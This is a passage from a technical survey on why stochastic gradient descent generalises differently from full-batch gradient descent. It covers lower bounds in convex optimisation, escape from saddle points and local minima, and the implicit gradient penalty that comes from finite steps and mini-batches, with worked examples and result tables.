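Amir and colleagues showed that GD with a standard step-size schedule still needs about 1/ε⁴ steps when the loss includes a penalty on the length of w.

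A few months later, *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (Amir, Carmon and colleagues, 2021) extended the lower bound to every method that accesses the training set only through the full-batch loss and its gradient. This includes momentum, adaptive step sizes, any penalty chosen independently of the data, and GD with added noise. Noise that does not depend on the data therefore cannot close the gap, whatever its strength. The theorem does not cover noise with the same covariance as SGD's, because generating it requires the gradients of individual examples.

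### Why full-batch descent falls into the trap

In the 2021 construction, each example is a string of fair coin flips, one for each parameter, so it "flags" about half of the parameters. The loss on an example has three parts:

- a penalty equal to the length of the vector formed by the flagged parameters that are negative
- the value of the largest parameter, or zero if no parameter is positive
- a minute linear tilt, whose slope slightly raises each unflagged parameter and much more strongly lowers each flagged one.

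With enough parameters, thousands will by chance go unflagged in every training example. The training loss does not penalise making these parameters negative, but a new example will flag about half of them.

GD starts at zero, where the true risk is already close to its minimum. The first full gradient averages the tilt over all the examples. A single flag outweighs any number of missing ones, so this step raises the blind spots by a tiny amount and lowers everything else. The second part of the loss then dominates. Its gradient points along the largest parameter, which is a blind spot, so the next step lowers that parameter to about −η, and the step after that does the same to another blind spot. With η = 0.01, about 2,500 blind spots are at −0.01 after 2,500 steps, and the parameters have moved a distance of 0.01 × √2,500 = 0.5. The training loss is still about zero, but the loss on a new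 example is about 0.35.

SGD's first gradient comes from a single example, so the tilt raises about half the parameters, and hardly any of them are blind spots. If a later step makes one of these parameters negative, each remaining example has a 50% chance of flagging it, in which case the penalty pushes it back. Which parameters could be lowered without being pushed back depends on the remaining examples, which have not yet influenced SGD.

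A given parameter is a blind spot with probability 2^−N, so this construction needs more than 2^N parameters, which is far too many for any real dataset. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Livni, 2024) gives a construction that needs only a number of parameters proportional to N. It shows that GD with the usual learning rate has no better guarantee than the worst method of minimising the training loss.

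*All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2026) shows that, on some losses with a similar number of parameters, every method fails to generalise once it brings the training loss close enough to its minimum. GD reaches that point when ηT is of order N^1.5, or a million for 10,000 examples. The slow version of GD that does generalise stops when ηT is about √N, or 100, so it depends on early stopping as well as small steps.

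### Low true risk with a high training loss

The stability argument does not explain why SGD succeeds on these problems. Where the loss has a kink, even a step on a shared example can move the parameters of two runs further apart. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Koren, Livni and colleagues, 2022) constructs a convex problem on which one pass with η = 1/√N has an excess risk of order 1/√N, while the training loss stays above its minimum by an amount that does not shrink as N grows. The model does worse on its own training examples than on new ones. SGD is not stable here in any sense, because even the weakest notion of stability would imply a small gap between the training loss and the loss on new examples.

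Their construction again uses flags, but now they are rare. There are so many parameters that some will, by chance, be flagged in every early example and in none of the later ones. SGD moves these parameters after it has passed the early examples, and no later example corrects the move. New examples rarely flag these parameters, so the true risk stays low, but the early training examples now have a high loss.

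Ranade and Sahai (2026), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, found a similar effect in ordinary least squares, where the loss has no kinks. In one of their examples, each of 100 training inputs contains the same useful signal, along with 50,000 irrelevant coordinates that differ from one input to the next. Their formulas give the squared errors below, scaled so that always predicting zero has an error of 1.

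| Predictor | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 | 1 |
| One pass of SGD, learning rate 0.0002 | 23.7 | 0.067 |
| Exact fit that full-batch GD converges to | 0 | 0.70 |
| A single full-batch step, learning rate 0.0095 | 22.2 | 0.048 |

To give the signal its proper weight, SGD has to add a large multiple of each training input to the parameters. This also adds the input's own clutter, so the prediction on that input overshoots its label. A new input has unrelated clutter, which mostly cancels out. In a second pass, each step multiplies the error on its example by about −9, and both training and test error get worse.

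The single full-batch step has no gradient noise, yet it does slightly better than the SGD pass. Like that pass, it uses each example only once. Its learning rate is nearly three times the critical value, so repeating the step would not work either.

### What a second pass does

Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that a second pass of SGD with η = 1/√N can raise the excess risk from order 1/√N to a constant. From the end of the second pass onwards, the worst-case excess risk is of order η√T + 1/(ηT), the same as for full-batch GD, whether or not the examples are reshuffled between passes. A smaller learning rate helps only partly, since the best achievable order with two passes is N^−¼ and it takes about N passes to get back to 1/√N.

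The proof uses a loss whose gradients encode each example in the parameters. Once the parameters encode the whole training set, later gradients can lead to a point that fits every training example but does badly on new ones. This cannot happen during the first pass, because the classical guarantee for fresh examples applies.

The same damage can occur when SGD draws its examples at random with replacement, but only after about N log N steps, roughly the number needed to draw every example at least once. Koren and colleagues proved that after N steps, such a run still achieves the optimal rate if the final average gives more weight to the earlier points. The chance that draw t repeats an earlier one is at most (t − 1)/N, so most of the early draws are new examples.

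The first and second passes over the data use the same batch size and learning rate, so they have the same temperature, but the guarantee holds only for the first. Adding data-independent noise to GD does not produce it, and noiseless GD can match SGD if it takes enough tiny steps. In this setting the benefit comes from fresh data, and the noise is a side effect of using the examples one at a time.

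### Smoother problems and deep networks

The sudden overfitting in the second pass depends on kinks in the loss. For smooth convex losses and small enough steps, the stability bound from the previous section applies. With L = 1, 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.01, it limits the generalisation gap to 0.02 after one pass and 0.04 after two. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* shows that, on such losses, SGD with momentum can keep its excess risk at the optimal order for any number of passes if the learning rate is inversely proportional to the total number of steps.

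On some problems, repeating the data is better than a single pass. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) shows that in linear regression, the error of one-pass SGD grows with the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, and that many passes remove this dependence. In *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (2025), Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compared one-pass SGD with full-batch GD stopped at the best time. They constructed regression problems on which GD's error is larger by a factor that grows as a power of the number of examples. But when the variances of the inputs in different directions follow a power law, GD is never worse by more than a constant factor and is sometimes far better.

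*Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (2026) finds an advantage for GD in a non-convex problem where the output depends on a single unknown direction in a d-dimensional input. GD can find the direction with a number of examples proportional to d, while one-pass SGD appears to need an extra factor of log d, based on an earlier lower bound.

Deep networks meet some of the conditions of the negative theorems, since they often have more parameters than training examples and rectified linear units put kinks in their losses. But their losses are not convex, so even the guarantee for one pass of SGD does not apply to them. The negative theorems also concern worst-case losses, constructed so that the gradients encode the training set in the parameters and later lead SGD to a solution that generalises badly. There is no evidence that photographs or text produce such losses. If they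 did, a second pass would often make a network much less accurate on new data, but image networks routinely train for many passes and still classify most new images correctly.

*Never Go Full Batch* presents its theorem as the first theoretical evidence, for convex losses, of the small-batch advantage that Keskar and colleagues had reported in neural networks. However, Keskar and colleagues trained their networks for many passes over the data. From the second pass onwards, SGD and full-batch GD have the same worst-case bound for a given learning rate and number of steps, so the theorem does not explain why small batches did better in those networks.

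## Escape from saddle points and poor minima

On a convex loss, every critical point is a global minimum, so training cannot get stuck anywhere worse. A neural network's loss can have saddle points and poor local minima. Full-batch GD stops at such a point, while gradient noise usually keeps SGD moving, so noise might help in a way that theorems about convex losses cannot show.

The argument that gradient noise helps training escape is strongest for saddle points, although a tiny random displacement works about as well there as constant noise. It is weaker for poor minima, because the noise has to carry the parameters over a barrier, and it is unclear how often that happens in real networks.

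### How a small displacement grows at a saddle

The loss L = ½(x² − 0.1y²) has a saddle at the origin, with curvature 1 along x and −0.1 along y. With a learning rate of 0.1, each step of full-batch gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9 and y by 1.01, so x soon becomes negligible while y grows slowly. If y starts at exactly zero, gradient descent never escapes the saddle. It needs about 1,390 steps to reach y = 1 from y = 0.000001, and about 460 from y = 0.01.

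Gradient noise can supply the missing displacement. Suppose the noise along y has a standard deviation of 0.01. The random kicks add up, and the slope amplifies the early ones most. Their combined effect is about the same as starting at y = 0.007, so SGD reaches y = 1 after about 500 steps even when it starts at y = 0.

The number of steps needed to escape a saddle point depends only on the logarithm of the displacement, so making the displacement a hundred times larger saves about 460 steps, whatever its original size. A little noise at a saddle is therefore far better than none, and adding much more helps only slightly.

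### Guarantees for noisy descent

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved a formal version of this picture in *Escaping From Saddle Points*. They considered losses on which every critical point that is not a local minimum is a strict saddle, meaning that it has at least one direction of negative curvature. They analysed SGD with a random vector of fixed length added to each gradient to ensure noise in every direction. With a small learning rate η, this method comes within about √η of some local minimum after about 1/η² steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Those constants grow with the number of parameters, d. Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, put the growth at d⁴ or more, which would be at least 10²⁴ for a network with a million parameters.

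Jin and colleagues obtained a much better guarantee with a method that uses no mini-batches. It runs full-batch GD and, when the gradient becomes small, moves the parameters to a random point in a small ball around them, then waits a set number of steps before it can do so again. The method finds a point where the gradient is at most ε and no curvature is far below zero in about 1/ε² steps times a factor of log⁴ d. Plain GD needs about 1/ε² steps just to find a small gradient, which could be at a saddle. The points from which GD would stay stuck form a thin band, like the strip around y = 0 in the example, and a random displacement is very unlikely to land in it.

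A later analysis, *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019), gives about 1/ε⁴ steps for SGD with added perturbations, provided the stochastic gradients change smoothly with the parameters. For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 100 million steps, against 10,000 for perturbed full-batch GD. With more than 10,000 training examples, SGD on single examples would still need fewer gradient computations in total, again because each step takes less computation.

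These methods all add artificial noise. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, asked whether SGD's own noise is enough. They assumed that the average squared component of a single-example gradient along the direction of most negative curvature never falls below some positive constant. Under this assumption, the number of steps plain SGD needs to escape saddles does not depend on d. But the bound is of order 1/ε¹⁰, which is ten billion steps even for ε = 0.1. If full-batch GD takes an occasional SGD step as its random displacement, the bound falls to about 1/ε².

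They proved that the condition holds for a simple classification problem in which a flat boundary separates two classes. In their 2018 experiments on neural networks, the gradient noise had a substantial component along directions of negative curvature, whatever the width and depth of the network. If the noise were equally strong in all directions, a network with a million parameters would have only a millionth of the variance along any one direction, so the displacement there would be a thousand times smaller than the total displacement. In the two-variable example, a displacement a thousand times smaller adds about 690 steps to the escape. SGD's noise, which is more concentrated in the useful directions, therefore saves only a modest number of steps at a single saddle.

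### Full-batch descent from a random start

GD stays at the saddle in the example only if it starts with y exactly zero. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved more generally that GD has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle if it starts at a random point and its learning rate is below 1 divided by the largest curvature.

Near a strict saddle, the points from which GD converges to it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space, so they have no volume. Points further away can converge to the saddle only if GD eventually moves them onto this surface. With a small enough learning rate, each step is a smooth, reversible map, so the set of points that reach the surface after any number of steps also has no volume. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extends the result to saddles that are not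 isolated, such as those that form a continuous curve.

Neither theorem limits how long escape takes. In *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) constructed smooth losses on which GD passes d saddles in turn and takes exponentially many steps in d, even from an ordinary random start. GD with occasional random displacements needs only polynomially many steps.

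A simplified version shows the cause. Suppose there are three coordinates, each starting at 0.01, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first has a curvature of −0.1 from the start. Each of the others has a curvature of 1 until the one before it reaches 1, and −0.1 after that. While GD is leaving the first saddle, the second coordinate shrinks by 10% a step, so GD arrives at the second saddle almost exactly on the line that leads into it.

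| Saddle | Steps for full-batch GD | Steps with a displacement of 0.01 at each saddle |
|---|---|---|
| First | 460 | 460 |
| Second | 5,400 | 460 |
| Third | 62,000 | 460 |

Randomness therefore does help gradient descent escape saddle points in the worst case. But these theorems need only a small, occasional random perturbation, which works equally well with exact gradients, so they give no reason to prefer a batch of 100 to a batch of 10,000.

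### Critical points where the noise disappears

SGD's noise can fail to help it escape saddle points and poor minima, because the noise depends on the parameters. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) shows that SGD can settle at a point that full-batch GD would leave.

SGD can converge to a maximum even with two training examples and one parameter. Suppose the examples' losses are ½w² and −0.6w², so the full loss is their average, −0.05w², which has a maximum at w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.5, full-batch GD multiplies w by 1.05 at each step and moves away from the maximum. SGD with a batch size of 1 multiplies w by 0.5 or 1.6 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies w by 0.8, so a typical run shrinks w by 20% every two steps and converges to the maximum. The average of w over all possible runs still grows by 5% a step, but only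 because of a few runs that draw the factor 1.6 far more often than usual.

With a learning rate of 0.1, two steps, one of each kind, together multiply w by 1.008, so SGD escapes slowly. Escape is fastest at a learning rate of about 0.08. If the average curvature is −0.05 instead of −0.1, with the first example unchanged, w grows nearly four times more slowly even at the best learning rate. In the 2021 paper's simulations, escape at the best learning rate also slows towards a standstill as the average curvature approaches zero.

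Both single-example gradients are zero at w = 0, so the noise vanishes there and the condition that Daneshmand and colleagues assumed does not hold. The same thing happens in deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several weight matrices with no nonlinear operation in between. These networks can represent only linear functions, but their training loss is not convex. When training starts from very small weights, it moves from one saddle to the next, and at each stage the network learns one more singular value of the target matrix, starting with the largest. Each singular value is the strength of one independent pattern linking inputs to outputs.

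Under standard simplifying assumptions, when a two-layer network is trained by continuous full-batch gradient descent, its strength w on a pattern with target strength s follows dw/dt = 2(s − w)w. Starting from 0.001, w reaches half its target after 3.5 units of time if s = 1, after 6.2 if s = 0.5, and after 23 if s = 0.1. The network spends the long delays near saddles.

*Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in the two-layer case with exact labels, the variance of the gradient noise in w is proportional to (η/B)(s − w)²w². The variance is zero at the saddle, where w = 0 and where the escape argument most relies on noise. It is largest when the pattern is half learned and falls to zero again when the network has learned it completely. In the paper's experiments, SGD learned the patterns in the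 same order as full-batch GD but generally took longer.

The derivation assumes that the weight matrices stay balanced and aligned with the target, although experiments gave similar results when the matrices did not. The SDE predicted the timing of learning poorly. In one comparison, a simulation of the SDE learned every pattern in about 30 units of time, while SGD took about 200.

### The time to cross a barrier

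At a saddle, the noise only has to start the parameters moving away, and the gradient then continues the movement. In a local minimum, the gradient pushes the parameters back, so the noise has to carry them up to the lowest pass out of the valley, which is also a saddle. Physicists have studied escape from minima since 1940, when Hendrik Kramers analysed chemical reactions as particles escaping from wells.

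Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020), in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, adapted Kramers's method to SGD. They assumed that near a minimum the covariance of the gradient noise is H/B, where H is the Hessian. The average time to escape from a valley is then

τ = (2π/|λ_b|) × exp[(2BΔL/η) × (s/λ_a + (1 − s)/|λ_b|)]

Here ΔL is the barrier height, the loss at the pass minus the loss at the minimum. The curvature along the escape path is λ_a at the minimum and λ_b at the pass, where it is negative. The number s lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the shape of the path. The ratio B/η is the inverse of the temperature. The time τ is in SDE units, so the number of steps is τ/η.

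The exponent in the escape time is proportional to the barrier height and to the batch size. Doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate doubles the exponent, which squares the exponential factor. If the factor was 1,800, escape now takes 1,800 times as long. Doubling the learning rate as well restores the old exponent, in line with the linear scaling rule.

The curvature at the minimum also appears inside the exponent. The noise is stronger in a sharp valley, so SGD leaves it sooner than it leaves a flat valley with the same barrier. With white noise, which has constant strength in all directions, curvature affects only the factor in front of the exponential. The table gives escape times in steps for ΔL = 0.005, η = 0.1, λ_b = −1 and s = ½. The white noise acts in one dimension, and its strength is chosen so that its escape time matches SGD's in the middle row.

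| Curvature at the minimum | SGD, batch of 100 | SGD, batch of 200 | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33,000 | 17 million | 80,000 |
| 2 | 114,000 | 205 million | 114,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 million | 30 billion | 161,000 |

Xie and colleagues tested the formula in 2020 on an artificial function and on very small networks, two layers deep and ten units wide, with four small datasets. They repeated each escape 100 times. For escapes that took between 50 and 100,000 steps, the logarithm of the escape rate changed in proportion to the batch size, the inverse learning rate and the inverse sharpness, as the formula predicts.

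The sharpness test made a minimum sharper by rescaling all the parameters. This rescaling automatically multiplies the Hessian and the noise covariance by the same factor, so the test could not show whether the sharp minima that a network encounters in training have stronger noise than the flat ones.

The theory also assumes that the noise is weak and that the parameters spread out into a near-equilibrium within a valley before they escape. *Exponential escape efficiency of SGD from sharp minima in non-stationary regime* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion without the equilibrium assumption. Heskes found that diffusion models can give the wrong escape times, which is a harder problem. The formula is best used to tell whether increasing each quantity makes escape faster or slower, and the numbers in the table should be read only as illustrations.

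### Why noise that follows curvature climbs faster

Escape depends on the direction of the noise as well as its strength. Near a minimum with Hessian H, a random step with covariance C raises the loss by ½ tr(HC) on average, where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a fixed total variance, the loss rises most when the noise lies along the directions of greatest curvature.

The loss of a large network is nearly flat in most directions. Suppose that 10 directions out of 1,000 have a curvature of 1 and the rest have a curvature of 0.001. Noise spread evenly over all directions has only 1% of its variance in the ten steep ones. Noise with the same total variance, but with a covariance C proportional to the Hessian H, has about 91% there and raises the loss about 83 times as much per step. In *The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019), Zhanxing Zhu and colleagues used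 tr(HC) to measure how efficiently noise drives an optimiser out of a minimum. They found that SGD's noise drove it out of sharp minima more efficiently than evenly spread noise of the same overall size.

Researchers usually expect C to be proportional to H because of a result from statistics. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the model's predicted probabilities match the true ones, the average outer product of the single-example gradients equals the Hessian. Xie and colleagues found a correlation of up to 0.999 between the two matrices in a three-layer network trained on MNIST.

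Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, dispute that the noise covariance is exactly proportional to the Hessian. Training labels are fixed, so the model's predicted probabilities can match them only if it assigns a probability of 1 to every correct label, which a classifier with finite weights never does. The units also differ, because multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies the Hessian by 10 but the noise covariance by 100.

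They derived a different relation, in which the Hessian reflects the average curvature of the single-example losses and the noise covariance reflects the average of the squared curvature. Within a single fully connected layer, the noise variance along an eigenvector of the Hessian was roughly proportional to a power of the curvature in that direction. They proved that this power must lie between 1 and 2 if the curvature of every single-example loss is non-negative. Measured powers were near 1 for squared error and reached about 1.4 for cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. At a power of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. A network with several layers need not follow a single power.

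This supports the claim that SGD's noise is stronger in steeper directions, and suggests that treating the noise as proportional to curvature often understates the effect. It does not directly correct the escape formula, because the measured powers compare different directions at one point in training, while the formula compares different minima.

Noise also depends on how well the network fits the data. For linear regression with errors that are independent of the inputs, the single-example gradient covariance at the minimum is 2L times the Hessian, where L is the training loss. This link between noise and loss is consistent with Heskes's five-pattern experiment, in which SGD left poor minima more easily than good ones. At exact interpolation L is zero, so the noise vanishes and SGD cannot cross a barrier from there.

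### Smoothing away narrow minima

Robert Kleinberg, Yuanzhi Li and Yang Yuan proposed another way to view SGD in *An Alternative View: When Does SGD Escape Local Minima?* (2018). They treat each SGD step as a full-gradient step to a point y, followed by a random kick. The next gradient is therefore taken at a random point near y. On average, the points y follow full-batch GD on a smoothed loss, which replaces the loss at each point with its average over the possible kicks.

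The loss ½w² − 0.1 cos(10w) has its lowest point at w = 0 and poorer local minima near w = ±0.57, where full-batch GD with a small learning rate can get stuck. If each kick from the gradient noise is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.3, averaging the loss over the kicks shrinks the cosine term to about 1% of its size. The smoothed loss is convex, and its only minimum is at w = 0. Because smoothing removes narrow dips, SGD does not need a rare run of kicks to carry it over their edges. Smoothing barely changes a valley much wider than the kicks.

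Kleinberg and colleagues proved that SGD gets close to a target point, with reasonable probability, if the downhill direction of the smoothed loss always points sufficiently towards that point. They also reported that the loss surfaces of neural networks have this property locally. The random part of each step is proportional to the learning rate, so smoothing matters most when steps are large and batches are small. However, SGD follows the smoothed loss only on average, and the theorem applies to a network only where its loss surface meets the condition.

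### Evidence from neural networks

Noise can help training escape poor critical points only if training without noise would get stuck there. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du et al., 2018) proves that full-batch gradient descent can bring the training loss of a sufficiently wide two-layer network to zero from a random start. When a network is very wide, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the data. The gradient then stays large wherever the loss is high, and gradient descent meets no poor critical point on the way. The theorem requires a width of order N⁶ for N examples, far beyond any real network, so the proof that noise is unnecessary covers only an extreme case.

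Jin and colleagues list proofs that every local minimum is global in some simpler problems, including matrix completion and certain deep networks. An optimiser only has to escape saddle points in these problems, because they have no poor minima.

In *A Walk with SGD* (2018), Chen Xing, Devansh Arpit and colleagues also found that few SGD updates crossed a barrier. They measured the loss along the straight line between the parameters before and after each update. For most of training, the loss fell and then rose along this line, so the update had jumped from one wall of a valley to the other. They concluded that SGD bounces along at some height above the valley floor, which lets it travel far without meeting the barriers on the floor.

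Yang, Zhang and colleagues have since found that SGD does change valleys early in training (*Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2026). They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with a batch size of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At various checkpoints they switched to full-batch GD, which took the network down into the valley it was in at that point. They judged whether two runs had reached the same valley by comparing which test images the final networks misclassified.

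Switching at different early checkpoints led to clearly different networks. Every switch after a certain point, called the freezing time, led to much the same network. In most settings, freezing came no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly. Full-batch GD would always continue to the same endpoint, so the differences between endpoints must come from mini-batch noise.

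The two sets of observations are compatible. If SGD moves above the barriers early in training, it can change which valley it will end up in without climbing over a barrier in any single step. By the time the barriers are high compared with the noise, as Kramers's method requires, SGD has mostly stopped changing valleys. The final valley therefore depends more on the length of the early, mobile period than on the exponential escape times.

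Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, with 20 runs for each combination. At higher temperatures, networks took longer to freeze, measured in steps multiplied by the learning rate, and the final networks were more varied and flatter on average. This also explains how stronger noise can lead to flatter valleys even though, under the barrier formula, a larger batch makes the long-run preference for the flattest valley even stronger. SGD would need billions of steps to show that preference, as the table above indicates, and a training run stops changing valleys long before then. Stronger noise gives it more time to find a flatter one.

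### Better training or better generalisation

Leaving a saddle lowers the training loss. It can also improve test accuracy, because a network stuck at a saddle has not yet learned something useful. This improvement comes from better optimisation and does not narrow the generalisation gap. Leaving a saddle can even widen the gap. A deep linear network learns the weakest patterns last, and if the training labels are noisy, some of those patterns may be chance features of the training set. A network that leaves the last saddle sooner will then fit these chance features sooner.

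The same applies to a minimum with a high training loss. The random-label experiments suggest that such minima are not the main obstacle for large networks, since SGD fitted even those labels.

When several minima all fit the training data, training loss cannot explain differences in their test accuracy, so noise that leads SGD to a better minimum helps generalisation directly. Yang and colleagues compared final networks that all had zero training error and lay in valleys separated by barriers. In their MNIST experiments, test accuracy varied only weakly with the temperature. The best of the 20 runs at each setting improved more clearly, but more varied runs can produce a better best result without a better average.

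## The hidden penalty on mini-batch gradients

Escape from saddle points and valleys depends on random displacements. SGD also has a systematic bias, which remains after averaging over every possible order of the batches. Because each step has a finite length, training behaves roughly as if the loss contained an extra term that penalises large gradients. With small batches, the penalty applies to each batch's gradient, not just to the average gradient. This could help a network generalise even if noise never carried it over a barrier. But the penalty vanishes once the network fits every example, unless something such as random errors in the labels sustains the noise.

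### How a finite step changes the loss

With infinitely small steps, full-batch GD would follow a smooth path called gradient flow, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). A step of length η leaves this path because the gradient changes along the way, but the step uses only the gradient at its starting point. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (Barrett and Dherin, 2020) calculates the effect with backward error analysis, a technique from the numerical solution of differential equations. The analysis finds a slightly different loss whose gradient flow passes through the points that GD visits.

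If H is the Hessian, gradient flow on L moves the parameters in time η to

θ − η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L + terms of order η³

A GD step has only the first two terms. Now add an unknown correction ηL₁ to the loss. The flow then moves the parameters by a further −η²∇L₁, and this cancels the third term if ∇L₁ = ½H∇L. Since the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, the correction is L₁ = ¼‖∇L‖². GD therefore follows, to second order in η, the gradient flow of the modified loss

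L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²

For the loss ½w² with η = 0.1, a GD step takes w from 1 to 0.9. In the same time, gradient flow reaches 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified loss.

The penalty favours routes with gentler slopes. It doesn't help GD leave a poor local minimum, because every local minimum of L is also a local minimum of the modified loss. But if many minima fit the data, the penalty can change which one GD reaches by changing its route.

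*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses the coefficient as a known answer to check a method of measuring implicit regularisation. Its experiment compares one GD step with gradient flow over the same time, because comparing the step with −η∇L would show no difference. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extends backward error analysis to Adam and the related optimiser RMSProp.

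### The part that comes from mini-batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived the corresponding penalty for SGD that uses every example exactly once per epoch. Suppose there are m = N/B batches, and let gⱼ and Hⱼ be the gradient and Hessian of batch j at the start of the epoch. When batch j has its turn, the earlier batches have already moved the parameters by −η times the sum of their gradients. This changes the gradient of batch j by −ηHⱼ times the same sum. To second order, the whole epoch moves the parameters by

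−mη∇L + η² × (the sum of Hⱼgₖ over all pairs in which k comes before j)

In a random order, k comes before j half the time, so the average of the second term is half the sum over all pairs of different batches. Gradient flow over the same time, mη, gives half the sum over all pairs, including those with j = k. SGD therefore lacks the terms ½η²Hⱼgⱼ, because each batch takes its whole step without updating its own gradient on the way. Over a time of mη, the missing terms have the same effect as changing the loss to

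L + (η/4m) Σⱼ ‖gⱼ‖²

The average squared gradient equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the modified loss splits into

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (η/4m) Σⱼ ‖gⱼ − ∇L‖²

The middle term is the full-batch penalty. The last term comes from gradient noise, so full-batch training lacks it. Averaged over all ways of dividing the data into batches, the last term is about (η/4B) tr Σ when B is much smaller than N, where Σ is the covariance of single-example gradients. Its coefficient is proportional to the temperature η/B, which is consistent with the linear scaling rule.

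The noise penalty moves the solution when two examples have losses ½w² and (3/2)(w − 4)². The full loss is their average, which is lowest at w = 3. With a batch size of 1 and η = 0.1, the modified loss is lowest at w = 3.07. An exact calculation over both orders of the examples shows that the average position at the end of each epoch settles at 3.08. SGD has moved towards w = 4, the minimum of the steeper example's loss, where the two gradients differ less. In the four-example problem of the first section, the variance of the gradients is the same at every w, so the noise penalty is constant and has no effect.

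The penalty also depends on how examples are drawn. If SGD draws each batch independently, the same batch can come up twice in a row, which on average restores the missing terms. The average position in the two-example problem then settles at exactly 3. Geiping and colleagues give formulas for both ways of drawing examples. With independent draws, the average drift includes only the full-batch penalty, and the noise remains as random motion. *On the Trajectories of SGD Without Replacement* (2023) also finds an extra penalty on gradient variance when each epoch uses every example once, compared with either full-batch GD or independent draws. A single step does follow the gradient flow of its own batch's loss plus η/4 times that batch's squared gradient, as *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) points out, but this combined loss changes at every step.

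The noise penalty does not require randomness. To first order in η, a full epoch moves the parameters by −mη∇L regardless of the sequence of batches. Smith and colleagues show that going through the batches in one sequence and then in reverse gives the same second-order correction as averaging over all sequences. A fixed schedule of different batches could therefore produce the penalty, so "noise" here refers more to differences between the batches' gradients than to chance.

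### Adding the penalty explicitly

In 2020 Barrett and Dherin trained five-layer networks on MNIST with learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.5. Networks trained with larger rates reached higher peak test accuracy and had smaller gradients at that peak. A larger learning rate changes many things at once, so they also added the full-batch penalty directly to the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and test accuracy rose by more than 12%. This result shows that a gradient penalty can help, but it is only weak evidence about mini-batches.

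Smith and colleagues tested the mini-batch penalty in 2021. They trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with a batch size of 32, without momentum or learning-rate decay. In one set of runs, they varied the learning rate. In the other, they fixed it at a small value, 2⁻⁹ (about 0.002), and varied an explicit coefficient λ that replaced η in the penalty. If the penalty explains why larger learning rates help, the two sets should give similar results.

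They largely did. The best test accuracy came at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶ in the first set and at λ = 2⁻⁶ in the second. Without the explicit penalty, the best learning rate for test accuracy was 16 times the best one for training accuracy. With λ = 2⁻⁶, a learning rate of 2⁻⁸ was best for both. Different batch sizes also gave similar test accuracy if λ/B stayed the same.

The agreement was weaker for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The best λ was eight times the best learning rate, and the network reached a higher test accuracy with the explicit penalty than with any learning rate alone.

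Smith and colleagues also tried to separate the penalty from the temperature. They took n small steps of length α on each batch before moving to the next. To first order this is the same as one step of length nα, so it has the same temperature, but the penalty depends on α alone. On CIFAR-10, a larger Wide-ResNet trained for 400 epochs reached 93.5% test accuracy with n = 1 and 88.8% with n = 16, each at its best learning rate. The n = 16 runs did worse despite making 16 times as many updates. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy also varied with α rather than nα. These results count against the view that temperature alone determines how well SGD generalises, although repeated steps on one batch also reduced the largest stable α.

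In *Disentangling the Mechanisms Behind Implicit Regularization in SGD*, Novack, Kaur and colleagues (2022) tested more broadly whether the penalty could make up for a large batch. They trained a ResNet-18 on four image datasets with batches of 128 and 5,120. For the large batches, they also tried penalising the squared gradients of "micro-batches" of 128 examples within each batch. A variant, the Fisher penalty, computed those gradients with labels drawn from the network's own predictions. They tuned the learning rate and penalty strength separately for each method.

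| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 128 | 92.33 | 71.01 | 39.64 | 93.69 |
| Batch of 5,120 | 90.00 | 66.45 | 27.71 | 90.37 |
| Batch of 5,120, gradient penalty | 91.98 | 70.22 | 37.78 | 92.77 |
| Batch of 5,120, Fisher penalty | 91.79 | 71.19 | 40.25 | 93.72 |

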